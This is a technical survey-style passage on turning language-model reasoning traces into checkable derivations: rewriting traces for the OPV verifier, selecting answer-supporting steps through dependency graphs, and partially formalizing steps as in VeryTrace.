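Wu and colleagues could not get the reasoning models to write complete solution sections by changing the prompt. They instead sampled 8 to 12 traces per problem from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen families and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the thinking. The rewrite was meant to keep every calculation, enumeration and case analysis while removing failed attempts, repeated calculations and assumptions that the reasoning model had overturned.

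The prompt describes DeepSeek-V3 as a student who is good at mathematics and calls the trace a "standard solution", the term for a model answer in a textbook. It doesn't mention that the trace is another model's rough work or that it may be wrong. It also doesn't tell DeepSeek-V3 to remove abandoned attempts, so the model has to infer this from the request for a clear, well-structured solution.

The prompt also has two requirements that can conflict. The new solution must "leave no logical gaps", with every step following from the one before, and it must not contain methods, concepts or information that are missing from the original. A real standard solution can meet both requirements because it has no serious gaps. When a trace contains a guess, DeepSeek-V3 can't meet both, because copying the guess leaves a gap and proving it adds information. The prompt doesn't specify which requirement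 takes priority, and the rewriter has no way to mark a step as unproved.

Calling the trace a standard solution probably makes silent repair more likely. A student who finds a gap in a textbook answer reasonably assumes the author knew the missing argument, and fills it in. DeepSeek-AI's earlier prompt for the same model at least told it not to try to solve the problem itself, but Wu and colleagues included no such rule.

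The *ODSA* prompt resolves the conflict by telling the rewriter to "Extract faithfully rather than improve". The rewriter must not invent a justification, and it must write "(asserted)" beside any claim that the source does not justify. A model may still fail to follow these instructions, but they give it a permitted way to write an unproved step, and a verifier can treat the mark as a reason to stop.

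### Training a verifier on the rewritten solutions

The problems ranged from school mathematics to undergraduate level. Wu and colleagues excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions because a model can guess the answers. Three experts independently marked each rewritten solution with the help of a reference solution, giving the position of the first wrong step and a short explanation. A solution entered the dataset as correct only if none of the three found an error, and as wrong only if at least two located an error within two steps of each other. Wu and colleagues discarded the rest.

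The experts also had to accept an imperfect step if it came before the first definite error and two or three sentences could easily correct it. This keeps them from rejecting a good solution over a trivial omission, but it also means that some solutions labeled "correct" in this dataset have small gaps.

The verifier receives a problem P and a solution S with n steps, numbered 0 to n − 1. It writes an explanation and a number ℓ, the position of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. It stops at the first error because later steps may depend on it.

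Expert time was the scarce resource, so Wu and colleagues spent most of it on solutions that the current verifier found difficult. They ran the verifier N times on each solution and computed

consistency(S) = (largest number of runs that gave the same ℓ) / N

If three of eight runs mark step 2 as wrong and no other verdict is more common, the consistency is 0.375. Solutions went to the experts if their consistency was below 0.25 in the first round or below 0.5 in the second. These uncertain cases took up 80 percent of the annotation budget. The other 20 percent went to solutions on which the verifier was consistent, to catch cases where it was consistently wrong.

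After each round, the team trained the verifier in two ways. They sampled many written verifications from it and from other strong models, kept those that agreed with the experts on the position of the error, and trained the verifier to imitate them. They also used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the verifier's answer ℓ and the experts' answer ℓ*:

- −1 if the verifier is wrong about whether the solution contains an error;
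- λ^|ℓ − ℓ*| otherwise, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

With λ at 0.5, for example, the verifier would score 1 for the exact step, 0.5 for a neighbouring step and 0.25 for a step two places away. The verifier then selected the next batch for the experts, and the cycle repeated. By the end, the experts had marked over 40,000 solutions.

### What the verifier found

Wu and colleagues set aside 2,202 marked solutions as a benchmark, about half of them with errors. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of solutions judged correct that are correct) and recall (the share of correct solutions judged correct). OPV, with 32 billion parameters, scored 83.1 without access to reference answers, and the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview scored 76.3. These scores count any report of an error in a wrong solution as a success, even if the verifier names the wrong step. When the verifiers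 had to name the exact step, OPV scored 74.7 and Qwen3-Max-Preview 67.3.

Some of this lead may come from familiarity, because OPV, unlike the other models, had trained on solutions that came from the same rewriter and that experts had marked under the same rules. On ProcessBench, an older benchmark whose solutions come from models without a thinking phase, OPV scored 93.8, slightly below DeepSeek-R1-0528 (94.1) and gpt-oss-120b (94.2). However, Wu and colleagues consider ProcessBench too easy to distinguish between good verifiers.

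They then used OPV to audit a public training dataset of DeepSeek-R1-0528 outputs, which its makers had filtered only by final answer. OPV checked about 674,000 mathematical entries eight times each and flagged the 53,700 in which at least six checks reported an error. Experts examined 50 of the flagged entries and upheld 44. Of these, 24 had errors of logic, 19 altered the problem or added a false condition, and one was not a mathematics problem at all. The estimate follows directly:

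(53,700 / 674,000) × (44 / 50) = 7.0 percent

About 7 percent of these entries reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. Because the check covered only 50 entries, sampling error alone could put the figure anywhere from about 6 to 7.5 percent. The true share is probably higher, because the calculation omits errors that OPV missed.

To save money, the audit skipped the rewriting and used the solution sections that came with the dataset. The 7.0 percent is therefore a rate for solution sections, and some of the traces behind them may have been sound. In two of the six wrongly flagged entries, the solution was correct but its original summary had introduced a logical gap. Wu and colleagues take these two cases as a reason to rewrite from the trace. The cases support that conclusion, but they don't show how often DeepSeek-V3 introduces such gaps itself.

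Wu and colleagues also used OPV to choose among a model's answers to 2025 AIME problems. They took 64 solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, had OPV check each one 64 times, and weighted the vote for each answer by how often its solutions passed. Accuracy reached 73.3 percent, 6.7 points higher than with a simple majority vote. Here too they used the original solution sections instead of rewriting them, to save compute and to "avoid introducing extra noise". The concern about noise suggests that rewriting may not fully preserve the reasoning.

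### An untested claim about the summaries

Wu and colleagues call the summary a "faithful proxy" for the underlying reasoning, but they do not report measuring its faithfulness. The experts marked pairs of problem and summary, so every label describes what DeepSeek-V3 wrote. If DeepSeek-V3 repaired a faulty trace or garbled a sound one, the label is still accurate for the summary the verifier learns from, but it does not show whether the original reasoning was correct. The paper also does not test a verifier on the raw traces of the same solutions, so it does not directly test whether rewriting makes errors easier to find.

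The benchmark does show that DeepSeek-V3 didn't repair everything, since over a thousand of its rewritten solutions contain errors. But nobody can tell from this how many other errors it removed, or how many of the remaining ones it introduced. (A later section covers ways to measure silent repair.)

One of the flagged entries from the audit shows how easily a repair could happen. The problem is to minimise

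P = (a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴)(1/a⁴ + 1/b⁴ + 1/c⁴)

for positive numbers with a + b ≤ c. The solution assumes that a = b because the problem treats a and b alike, and gets 297/8. It later asserts that other values of a and b give a larger P, again without proof. The answer is right, and OPV correctly objected to the assumption.

A good mathematician can fill this gap in a few lines. Let q = (a⁴ + b⁴)(1/a⁴ + 1/b⁴), which is at least 4, and let u = c⁴(1/a⁴ + 1/b⁴). Multiplying out gives P = 1 + q + u + q/u. Since c ≥ a + b ≥ 2√(ab), we have c⁴ ≥ 16a²b², and 1/a⁴ + 1/b⁴ is at least 2/(a²b²), so u ≥ 32. Therefore P ≥ 5 + u + 4/u. For u ≥ 32, the right side is smallest at u = 32, where it equals 297/8.

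A rewriter told to leave no logical gaps could have replaced the assumption with this argument. OPV would then have had nothing to flag, and the entry would have stayed in the training data as an example of sound reasoning. Here the verifier was given the original text, so the flaw was still visible.

### Rewriting for other purposes

Other projects have written similar instructions but did not judge the results by whether a verifier could check them. Jiang and colleagues studied whether the shape of a trace predicts a correct answer. Their system, LCoT2Tree, has DeepSeek-V3 extract a numbered sketch of the "validated" steps, leaving out backtracking and repeated checks. It then places the fragments of the trace on a tree according to their step in the sketch.

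Much of the sketch prompt would suit a checker, since the rewriter must not skip or merge steps and should use the original wording where possible. But the rewriter must also find the error-free "correct version" of each step. This is good advice when an arithmetic slip is corrected later in the trace. If the slip is never corrected, the trace contains no correct version of that step, so the rewriter has to fix the step, drop it or disobey the instruction. This must have come up often, because half of the responses in the study had wrong answers.

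Using the trees to predict whether an answer was correct was more accurate than using trace length, by 5.63 percentage points on average. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, prediction accuracy rose from 63.0 to 75.9 percent. The predictor used features such as the depth of a fragment, the number of branches and the running token count, but not the mathematical content. Jiang and colleagues would therefore have found much the same result if DeepSeek-V3 had corrected half of the steps without flagging the changes, as long as the tree kept its shape.

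Luo and colleagues at Alibaba built DLCoT, a framework that prepares traces for training smaller models. It groups similar attempts within a trace and labels each one correct, incorrect or incomplete. An attempt counts as correct if its final answer matches the standard solution, even if it contains errors along the way, but a second label records those errors word for word. DLCoT then deletes some attempts and makes small edits so that the remaining text reads smoothly.

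Removing all redundant attempts mostly helped the trained models. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 46.7 to 53.3 percent. When Luo and colleagues also removed the wrong attempts, it fell to 40.0 percent. Three other models also did worse on AIME after the second deletion, though one, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, improved on two easier tests. AIME has only 30 problems, so these differences represent a few questions. Luo and colleagues suggest that the wrong attempts gave the models varied approaches and examples of self-correction.

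This finding does not apply to checking, because a verifier needs only the argument that supports the answer, even if a student model may benefit from seeing an attempt fail. DLCoT's requirement of exact copying is more useful to a verifier, since a passage that a model has only cut out and moved can't contain a new proof.

Lyu and colleagues, who also aimed to train smaller models, compared four degrees of rewriting, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the rewriter. They measured how much of the new text came from the original in runs of at least five tokens, and had another model judge whether the final answer was still the same. The first two columns of figures below are for long traces. The last two give the mathematics accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on traces that the rewriter aimed to cut to half their original length. These last two columns use different tests, so their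 figures are comparable only within a column.

| What the rewriter may do | Text copied (median) | Same answer | Accuracy, short traces | Accuracy, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: delete surplus words only | 66% | 94% | 68.1% | 20.9% |
| Level 2: keep, delete, shorten or merge steps | 19% | 91% | 58.8% | 23.9% |
| Level 3: retain only the key information | 10% | 87% | 58.0% | 21.2% |
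| Level 4: write a new solution to a template | 4% | 86% | 49.4% | 23.2% |

When the traces were not rewritten, the model scored 67.1 percent with short traces and 27.1 percent with long ones. Lyu and colleagues conclude that heavier rewriting steadily harms training in mathematics. Their results for short traces support this, but scores with long traces, which most need cleaning, do not fall steadily as rewriting gets heavier.

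The column on answers is more worrying for a checker. About one rewritten trace in seven no longer reached the original answer at level 4, and about one in seventeen at level 1. Anyone who uses a rewriter should compare the two answers, which easily detects these cases, but changed steps that still lead to the original answer are harder to find. Copying also has a drawback, because the text at level 1 was choppy, and a model grading coherence usually ranked it below a version made by automatic deletion.

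The level 2 prompt is a particularly bad template for extraction because it instructs the rewriter to delete any step that is redundant, unnecessary or "logically flawed". This removes the flawed steps a verifier is supposed to find, though it may be reasonable for training data.

A worked example in the same paper shows what can happen to an error, although Lyu and colleagues include it only to illustrate the four styles. The question is how much energy it takes to accelerate a mass of 1 kg from 2 to 6 metres per second, and how the reference frame matters. The original correctly subtracts 2 joules from 18 to get 16, but then falsely claims that the energy needed is the same for every observer. For an observer moving at 2 metres per second in the same direction, the mass goes from 0 to 4 metres per second and gains only 8 joules.

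The level 1 version keeps the false claim almost word for word. The level 4 version strengthens it, stating that the change in energy is the same in all inertial frames. At level 3, the claim becomes a vague remark that 16 joules is a "consistent and relevant value" for this scenario. A verifier would find little to object to in that remark, even though the original contains a plain physics error. The level 3 prompt forbids adding information, and the rewriter largely complied, but it still removed the error by making the claim less specific. A ban on additions therefore doesn't prevent silent repair.

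### A strict and a loose instruction

The counting problem from the first section shows how much the rewrite depends on the instruction. In the original trace, the model extrapolates a pattern from nine cases, rounds 66.7 up to 67, then finds that 100 fails and answers 66.

A strict instruction, along the lines of the *ODSA* prompt, would be to copy each claim that the answer rests on, with the reason the trace gives, and to write "(asserted)" where it gives none. A rewriter that obeyed might produce this:

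1. For n from 1 to 9, calculation shows that 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 work.
2. Two in every three values of n work (asserted).
3. Two thirds of 100 is 66.7, which rounds up to 67.
4. The number 100 fails, so the count is 66 instead of 67 (asserted).

This is even stricter than version A in the first section, which had "66 or 67" in its third step. The trace never narrows the count to those two numbers. It rounds up, finds one failure and subtracts one, with no reason given for why a single failure should lower the total. Version A made the ending slightly more orderly, which shows how hard it is to tidy an argument without improving it.

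A loose instruction, like OPV's, would be to turn the text into a complete solution with no logical gaps, using only what is there. The result could be version B, with its full proof from remainders, but a much smaller change is enough:

1. For n from 1 to 9, calculation shows that 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 work.
2. Whether 6 divides n(n+1) depends only on the remainder of n on division by 6, so the pattern of one failure and two successes continues.
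3. The numbers 1 to 99 form 33 groups of three, which gives 66.
4. The number 100 fails, so the count is 66.

The first half of step 2 turns the guess into a proof, because the nine calculated cases cover every possible remainder. A rewriter could easily see this as clarification, which the OPV prompt encourages, and a reader comparing the two texts quickly might miss it. The verifier would correctly pass the solution, since every step is valid.

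OPV might accept the guess even if the rewriter copied it. Its verification prompt rules out guessing and incomplete induction, so it should stop at the second step. But the experts who labeled its training data were allowed to excuse a flaw that two or three sentences could easily correct, and this one needs only one sentence. A team that wants to catch such guesses has to give both its rewriter and its annotators a stricter rule.

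## Selecting the steps that support the answer

In extraction by selection, a program copies some of the steps from the raw trace and writes nothing new. It can't repair an argument by adding sentences, as a rewriter can, and anyone can confirm with a plain text search that each sentence of the result occurs in the trace.

Choosing the steps is the hard part. A *labeller*, usually a model, has to decide what each step depends on. Its mistakes are harder to see than a rewriter's because they add no new text.

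### Support sets

A *dependency graph* has a node for each step of the trace and an arrow to that step from each earlier step it relies on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) defines a step's premises so that a verifier can check the step from them alone, but not if any one of them is missing.

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) give a similar definition for a whole trace. Write q for the problem, A₁, …, Aₙ for the steps and Y for the final answer. A *minimal support set* σ(Aᵢ) is a set S of steps before Aᵢ such that

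- q and S together suffice to derive Aᵢ, and
- q and any smaller part of S do not.

The answer Y also has a support set. A step is *answer-reaching* if a chain of supports connects it to Y, and *off-path* otherwise. Because the members of a support set act jointly, the supports form a hypergraph, a graph in which a single arrow can start from several steps.

A step can have several minimal support sets, such as when the model derives the same result twice, and the labeller has to pick one. Plain repetition is easier to handle. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) builds similar graphs to train models to waste fewer words, and it uses a separate type of arrow for a step that only repeats an earlier one. A selection program can follow that arrow back to the original step.

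If σ(Aᵢ) is empty, the step follows from the problem alone, whereas a step has no support set if nothing before it suffices. Liu and colleagues assign a support set to every step, which suits their aim of comparing the written links with the model's own dependence on earlier steps. A checker can't assume that every step has one, because it is meant to find the steps that lack sufficient support.

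### Working back from the answer

To allow checking, the labeller has to record which earlier steps the trace relies on and whether they are enough.

1. Split the trace into numbered steps.
2. For each step, record a minimal support set. If no set suffices, record the steps that the trace relies on and flag the gap.
3. Start a collection with the final answer. Add the supports of everything in it, and repeat until nothing new turns up.
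4. Copy the collected steps in their original order. Supports always come earlier, so every step follows its premises.
5. Print the flags beside the derivation.

Only the first two stages need judgment, and a few lines of code can do the rest. In the counting trace, where the model looks for the values of n from 1 to 100 that make n(n+1) divisible by 6, the labeller might produce this table.

| Step | Relies on | Is that enough? |
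|---|---|---|
| t1: tests n = 1 to 9 | the problem | yes |
| t2: starts another count and drops it | the problem | it reaches no result |
| t3: two in every three values work | t1 | no, t1 covers only nine values |
| t4: two thirds of 100, rounded up to 67 | t3 | no, nothing justifies rounding up |
| t5: 100 fails, so 66 | t3 | yes |

Collecting backwards from t5 adds t3 and then t1. The derivation is t1, t3, t5, with t3 flagged. It excludes the abandoned count in t2 and the withdrawn 67 in t4.

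The omission of t4 is open to dispute. By the definition, t5 doesn't need it, because t3 and the failure of 100 are enough to give 66 by counting in blocks of three, as in version B. But the trace never mentions blocks. The model gets 66 by subtracting 1 from 67, which is why the strict rewrite in the previous section kept the 67. A support set contains what would be enough for a step, so it can form a better argument than the one the model wrote.

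Selecting steps can also silently repair a gap in the reasoning. A labeller that thinks of the point about remainders from the loose rewrite may record t1 as sufficient, which would remove the flag on t3 even though every copied sentence is in the trace. The instruction should therefore be to judge whether a step follows by the reasoning the trace gives, because a strong model can find some way to derive almost any true statement.

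### How well people and models draw the graph

The most detailed graphs of raw traces come from *ReasoningFlow*, by Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026). They cut a trace into pieces no longer than a sentence and give each piece one of eight labels: planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection or conclusion. Fourteen other labels describe the links between pieces. For instance, "infer" joins a premise to its result, "verify" joins a result to the decision to check it, and "attack" joins a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it. The premises linked to a piece should form a minimal and complete set, as Mukherjee and colleagues define it.

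Four members of the team labelled 31 traces by hand, about 2,100 pieces in all, with two people working separately on each trace. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.885 for the pieces and 0.919 for the links. This is high, but the labellers also designed the scheme and started from the same division of the text, so outside labellers would probably agree less.

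Models do much worse on the links. The best of five, Gemini-3.1-Pro, reached an F1 score of 0.646 against the human labels, even with the text already divided. Some of its errors concern only the type of link. On 30 other traces, where a person corrected automatic labels instead, the score was 0.869. That score overstates accuracy because someone who edits a finished graph tends to leave doubtful links in place, and Lee and colleagues expect lower agreement with labels that people make from scratch.

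They nevertheless automatically labelled 1,260 traces from five models, containing about 247,700 pieces in total. They report spending roughly $2,600, or about $2 per trace. QwQ's traces on AIME problems averaged 456 pieces.

Labellers tend to draw too many links. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on tidier solutions, most of which came from models without a thinking phase. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o found 90 percent of the true premises, but only 69 percent of the premises it named were right. Newer models will do better, but extra links are the safer error for selection, because they usually just keep an unnecessary step, while a missing link can delete part of the proof.

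The *ReasoningFlow* labels don't separate proof from guesswork clearly enough for checking, because "infer" covers both. In an example from the annotation guide, a trace goes from the calculation 7² = 49 = 4 × 12 + 1 to the conjecture that every perfect square leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4. That link is labeled "infer", and the link from t1 to t3 would be too. However, the tested cases in t1 would be labeled as examples, so a program could flag any general claim that rests only on examples.

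### How much of a trace reaches the answer

Lee and colleagues had a model judge whether each reasoning step was correct, then used the graph to see where the wrong steps led. They averaged the results over three reasoning models and two benchmarks, AIME and GPQA Diamond. Of the wrong steps, 79.6 percent had no connection to the final answer, 14.4 percent led to a wrong answer, and 6.0 percent led to a right one. On AIME, the share of wrong steps with no connection to the final answer was 89.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 63.9 percent for GPT-OSS-120B.

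A verifier that stops at the first wrong step of a raw trace will usually stop at an error unrelated to the answer, which is the best argument for selecting steps before checking them. The 6.0 percent also matter, because these errors are in steps that support correct answers, and selection leaves them in place for the verifier to find.

The figures depend on how well the steps were judged and linked. In a hand check of 153 steps that the judge had called wrong, 30 were not errors. The team also inspected 30 wrong steps that the graph left unconnected. For three of them, the labeller had missed a link, so selection would have deleted an error that belonged in the derivation. With so small a sample, the true rate of missed links among such steps could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percent.

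With GPT-5.1 as the labeller, the unconnected share for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME barely changed, at 89.7 percent, but the share of errors that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0 to 1.1 percent. The two sets of labels therefore give similar estimates of how much faulty material to leave out, but differ much more on what the remaining errors did.

### Requiring complete support

A chain of links can look convincing even when one of its premises has no support. The backward search in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) catches this. A model takes one or two earlier segments and a later one, and labels the relation between them as entailment, "implied" (weak support), neutral or contradiction. A program discards the neutral relations and keeps contradictions only as evidence against a segment. It accepts weak support only if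 the nearest premise is fewer than three segments back.

The program then takes each segment in turn and works backwards. It needs only one of the segment's candidate premise sets to succeed, but every member of that set must have support of its own, all the way back to the question. The segment gets one of three labels:

- *supported*, if at least one set succeeds;
- *unsupported*, if candidate sets exist but all of them fail;
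- *orphan*, if there is no candidate set.

In one of their examples, a model gives advice on a patient who has had testicular pain, with a mild varicocele (enlarged veins) and a narrowed urinary opening. The advice ends with the claim that the patient needs no further imaging or surgical referral. Three pairs of earlier segments seemed to support this claim, but each pair contained an orphan, so the program labelled the claim unsupported. The physicians had also marked it wrong, because the patient needed a yearly ultrasound.

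The program also orphaned two segments that the physicians had marked correct. One was the inference that an emergency was unlikely because the patient had no fever, blood in the urine or sudden severe pain. The distance rule may have caused this error. The case description counts as the first segment, so weak support from it alone runs out by the fourth, and the inference was in the fifth.

Kohli and colleagues tested the method on 100 olympiad solutions (916 segments) and on 40 real cases from paediatric urology, in which two physicians had labelled 305 segments. They compared a model that judges every segment directly with the same model labelling relations for the search. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of good segments accepted and the share of bad segments caught.

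| Model | Maths, direct | Maths, search | Medicine, direct | Medicine, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.684 | 0.633 | 0.340 | 0.577 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.674 | 0.652 | 0.187 | 0.574 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.531 | 0.676 | 0.370 | 0.559 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.465 | 0.600 | 0.079 | 0.549 |

The search's large gains in medicine are over direct judges that accepted almost everything. Stronger judges leave much less room for improvement. Judging directly, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.568 in medicine, about the same as the best search, and DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 0.724 in mathematics, higher than every version of the search.

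For selection, the search's more serious weakness is that it rejects many sound steps. In mathematics, it accepted only 48 to 63 percent of the correct segments, depending on the model. A program that kept only the supported steps would leave gaps in most good proofs. The labels are better used to direct a reader's attention, and Kohli and colleagues warn that an orphan isn't necessarily false.

The search also accepts guesses too easily. The relation between t1 and t3 would probably be labeled "implied", and t1 is close enough to pass the distance rule, so t3 would count as supported. Someone checking a proof should accept only entailment.

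The method is also hard to apply to raw traces, because the number of combinations of premises and target to label grows quickly with the number of steps. The texts in these tests had about eight or nine segments each. Nine steps and a question give 165 combinations, while 200 steps give about 1.35 million. *ReasoningFlow* avoids this by asking the labeller for all the premises of a step in a single query.

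### Rules against filling gaps

The most useful published instructions for keeping gaps visible come from *Beyond Input Understanding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which investigates why models reason worse in languages such as Swahili. The study used GPT-5.4 to turn English solutions into graphs, then compared traces in other languages with those graphs. Each node contains a formula, a short description and a list of the earlier nodes it depends on.

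Under the prompt, GPT-5.4 must not solve the problem again or replace the argument with a cleaner one. If a solution states a maximum or minimum without proving it, the graph must present the result as a stated conclusion, without adding the missing inequality or construction. If the solution tries only one candidate value, the graph must keep that limitation. The prompt also includes the general rule "Do not hide uncertainty in the trace."

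These rules would have preserved the flaw in the minimisation problem from the previous section, where the solution assumed that a = b, because the graph would have recorded that step as an assumption. GPT-5.4 still has some room to repair errors when it converts prose into formulas, but much less than in a free rewrite.

Two annotators audited 240 instances and judged 97.5 percent of the points and 96.5 percent of the links valid, with fairly good agreement between them (Cohen's kappa of 0.753 and 0.770). These percentages don't measure how many necessary steps GPT-5.4 left out of the graphs. The sources were also easy, because Qwen3.6-Plus had written them as reference solutions. The prompt describes them as verified, but a prompt for raw traces shouldn't call the traces verified or standard solutions. Zhang and colleagues state that the graphs are not proof certificates.

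### Abandoned branches that the argument needs

The same prompt tells GPT-5.4 to ignore false starts and abandoned branches, and lists phrases that may reveal them, such as "wait", "actually" and "this failed". This is good advice for most detours, but it can break an argument by elimination. Suppose the problem states that exactly one of 119, 127 and 133 is prime and asks which. The trace has three steps.

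- e1. Maybe it is 119. No, that is 7 × 17.
- e2. Wait, try 133. That fails too, because it is 7 × 19.
- e3. So it must be 127.

The model never tested 127. It concluded "So it must be 127" (e3) because e1 and e2 had ruled out the other two numbers. The support set of e3 is therefore {e1, e2}, and neither step is enough without the other. Removing them as failed attempts would leave e3 as a bare assertion. Backward selection keeps both steps, provided that the labeller has linked them to e3.

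The labeller can make mistakes by using its own knowledge instead of the reasoning in the trace. A model that can immediately recognise 127 as prime may record that e3 follows from the problem alone, which leaves e1 and e2 off the path. To catch this error, one can hide the abandoned branch and check whether the rest of the trace still gives a reason for the next conclusion.

The search by Kohli and colleagues also has trouble with this example, because the complete argument needs three premises: e1, e2 and the problem's condition that exactly one number is prime. The search allows at most two premises, so no permitted set entails e3. The best label e3 can get is "implied", which the guess in t3 would also get.

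Arguments of this kind are common in real traces. Lee and colleagues counted 161 patterns of proof by contradiction and 2,514 in which a model assumed one option after another. The final answer in these searches doesn't always depend on the rejected options, but a program that deletes all of them will eventually delete part of a proof.

A selection program needs more than the link labels to decide which steps to keep. In a proof by contradiction, an "attack" link runs from an assumption to the statement that refutes it, and the argument needs both. The same label can also link a wrong value to its correction, in which case the argument needs only the correction. The program therefore has to check the step where the link starts and keep it if it is an assumption.

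Giving the labeller a name for such steps also helps. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) builds graphs from evidence statements and a known answer, and its prompt lists elimination as a separate step type, defined as "one candidate ruled out". Zhang and colleagues likewise allow points for cases and contradictions. But their prompt has no instructions for distinguishing a contradiction the proof needs from a branch that failed, so the outcome depends on how GPT-5.4 interprets the trace.

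### Corrected values and invented links

After a trace corrects a value, earlier steps can still contain the old one. Suppose a trace calculates the cost of three $4 pens as $14, adds a $5 notebook to get $19, and then continues: "Wait, the pens are $12, so $17." If the labeller marks the last step as depending on the earlier addition, the derivation will contain 14, 19 and 17, and a verifier will rightly reject it. If the labeller links the last step only to the problem, the derivation is consistent, but the reader has to work out where the other $5 came from.

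A program that only copies can't change 19 to 17. At best, it can drop the withdrawn value, find every later step that used it, and flag the ones the model never redid. A long calculation may have many such steps, in which case a rewriter told to mark its changes may be the better tool.

The later value can also be wrong. In the traces that Lee and colleagues studied, explicit corrections raised the share of correct statements from 64 to 84 percent, so about one in six corrected statements was still wrong. The corrected statements led to a correct final answer 20 percent of the time, and the originals did so 5 percent of the time. A rule that always deletes the original would therefore remove some steps that support a correct answer.

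The remaining danger is that the labeller invents a link. Chen and colleagues prompt GPT-5 to name the premises of each step, which should make the step "fully verifiable". GPT-5 must return only the premises and an explanation of why each is necessary. No reply in that format is correct for t3, because no earlier step proves the pattern. The labeller might name t1 and explain that it establishes the pattern. It might even name t2, since the dropped count would have proved the pattern if the model had finished it. The unfinished count would then appear in the derivation as the reason for t3, and nothing would mark the gap.

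One way to filter out such inventions is to compare several attempts at the same problem. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph for each of five traces, weights every link partly by the labelling model's stated confidence, and discards links whose average weight over the five is low. This is likely to remove a link that a labeller invents only once, but it may also remove a good argument that appears in only one trace. A model then writes a new trace from the merged graph. The new trace may be a better solution, but nobody can use it to grade any of the five originals.

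For a single trace, the remedy that takes less work is to let the labeller mark the earlier steps as insufficient, and to require it to quote the words in each premise that the later step uses. In the counting trace, the only words it could quote for t3 are the results for n = 1 to 9. Some formal translation methods also require declared premises for every step, so that a program can reject a step if its premises don't support it.

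## Translating the derivation into a form a machine can check

A derivation in ordinary language can be ambiguous, even if every sentence comes from the trace. A formal language removes much of this ambiguity, because a program can run each calculation and look up each premise. *Partial formalization* turns the calculations and the links between steps into code, and leaves the other inferences in words for a model to judge. *Full formalization* puts the whole argument into the language of a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. In both cases a translator, usually a model, writes the formal text and can add, drop or change things just as a rewriter can.

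### Steps that a program can run

The most detailed example of partial formalization is the system that Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) describe in *VeryTrace*. It starts by writing down the problem context, K = (F, A, C_inv, C_goal), which has four parts:

- F, the facts that the problem gives, such as the square where a robot starts;
- A, assumptions that hold throughout, whether stated or implied, such as that moving north increases the y-coordinate;
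- C_inv, constraints that must hold at every point, such as never entering a forbidden square;
- C_goal, constraints that must hold at the end, such as reaching the target.

The system also keeps a *reasoning state*, a list of variables with their current values. A step σ_t takes the current state s_t and a set of premises P_t, and produces a new state and a claim φ:

σ_t(type_t, s_t, P_t) = (s_{t+1}, φ_{t+1})

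The premises can only be facts, assumptions or earlier claims. Each step has one of four types.

- COMPUTE contains an assignment that a program can run, such as x = x + 1, and the value that x should have afterwards.
- ASSUME brings in a premise from the context.
- DEDUCE draws an inference in words and names its rule. The rule can be modus ponens (from A and "if A then B", infer B), conjunction, transitivity, or "direct", which covers any inference that doesn't fit the others.
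- CONCLUDE gives the final answer.

A program first confirms that each step has the fields its type requires and refers only to earlier steps. It then tests the constraints in every state and reruns the calculations. A model judges any constraint too vague to write as an expression. A model also audits each DEDUCE step, checking only whether the claim follows from the listed premises by the named rule. Finally, a model checks that the answer follows from the established claims. When a check fails, the system sends the step number and the reason back to the model that wrote the reasoning, which can try again for up to five rounds.

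The share of checks a program can handle depends on the subject. On AIME 2025 problems, a program handled 80.7 percent of the checks on COMPUTE steps and 10.8 percent of the checks on constraints. On CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships in short stories, the figures were 2.8 and 0.8 percent. When Zhong and colleagues replaced all the mechanical checks on constraints and calculations with model audits, accuracy on AIME fell from 90.0 to 83.3 percent, a difference of two problems out of 30. In a robot planning test, accuracy fell from 82 to 77 percent on the largest grids but rose from 98 to 99 percent on the smallest.

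VeryTrace's prompt for AIME problems tells the model to write small numbered steps, each with its premises, its reasoning and any change in a variable. VeryTrace therefore doesn't have to extract the steps from a raw trace. A trace full of abandoned attempts would first need one of the extraction methods in the previous sections.

### Extracting the premises without the trace

Suppose a problem forbids a robot from entering the square (2, 3), but the model's plan goes through it. A translator that has read the plan may leave the rule out of the context because the plan makes more sense without it, and every later check would then pass.

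Zhong and colleagues therefore split the translation in two. The first model call receives only the problem and writes the context, with instructions not to solve anything. The second receives the problem, the context and the reasoning, and writes the steps. To test whether splitting it helps, they compared this method with a single call that wrote both the context and the steps.

| Test | Two calls | One call |
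|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Robot planning, small grids (150) | 94.7% | 88.4% |
| Family relationships (150) | 69.3% | 70.7% |

The AIME results differ by one problem and the family-relationship results by two stories, so only the planning result provides much evidence. One would also expect the separation to help with planning, since those problems have explicit rules that a translator could omit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a separate pass may only add noise on the family stories, which contain few such rules.

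The separation offers much less protection against extra premises. The translator's prompt for the second call includes an instruction to combine the existing context with any further assumptions the reasoning mentions or relies on. The audit of an ASSUME step then checks only whether the assumption is consistent with the context.

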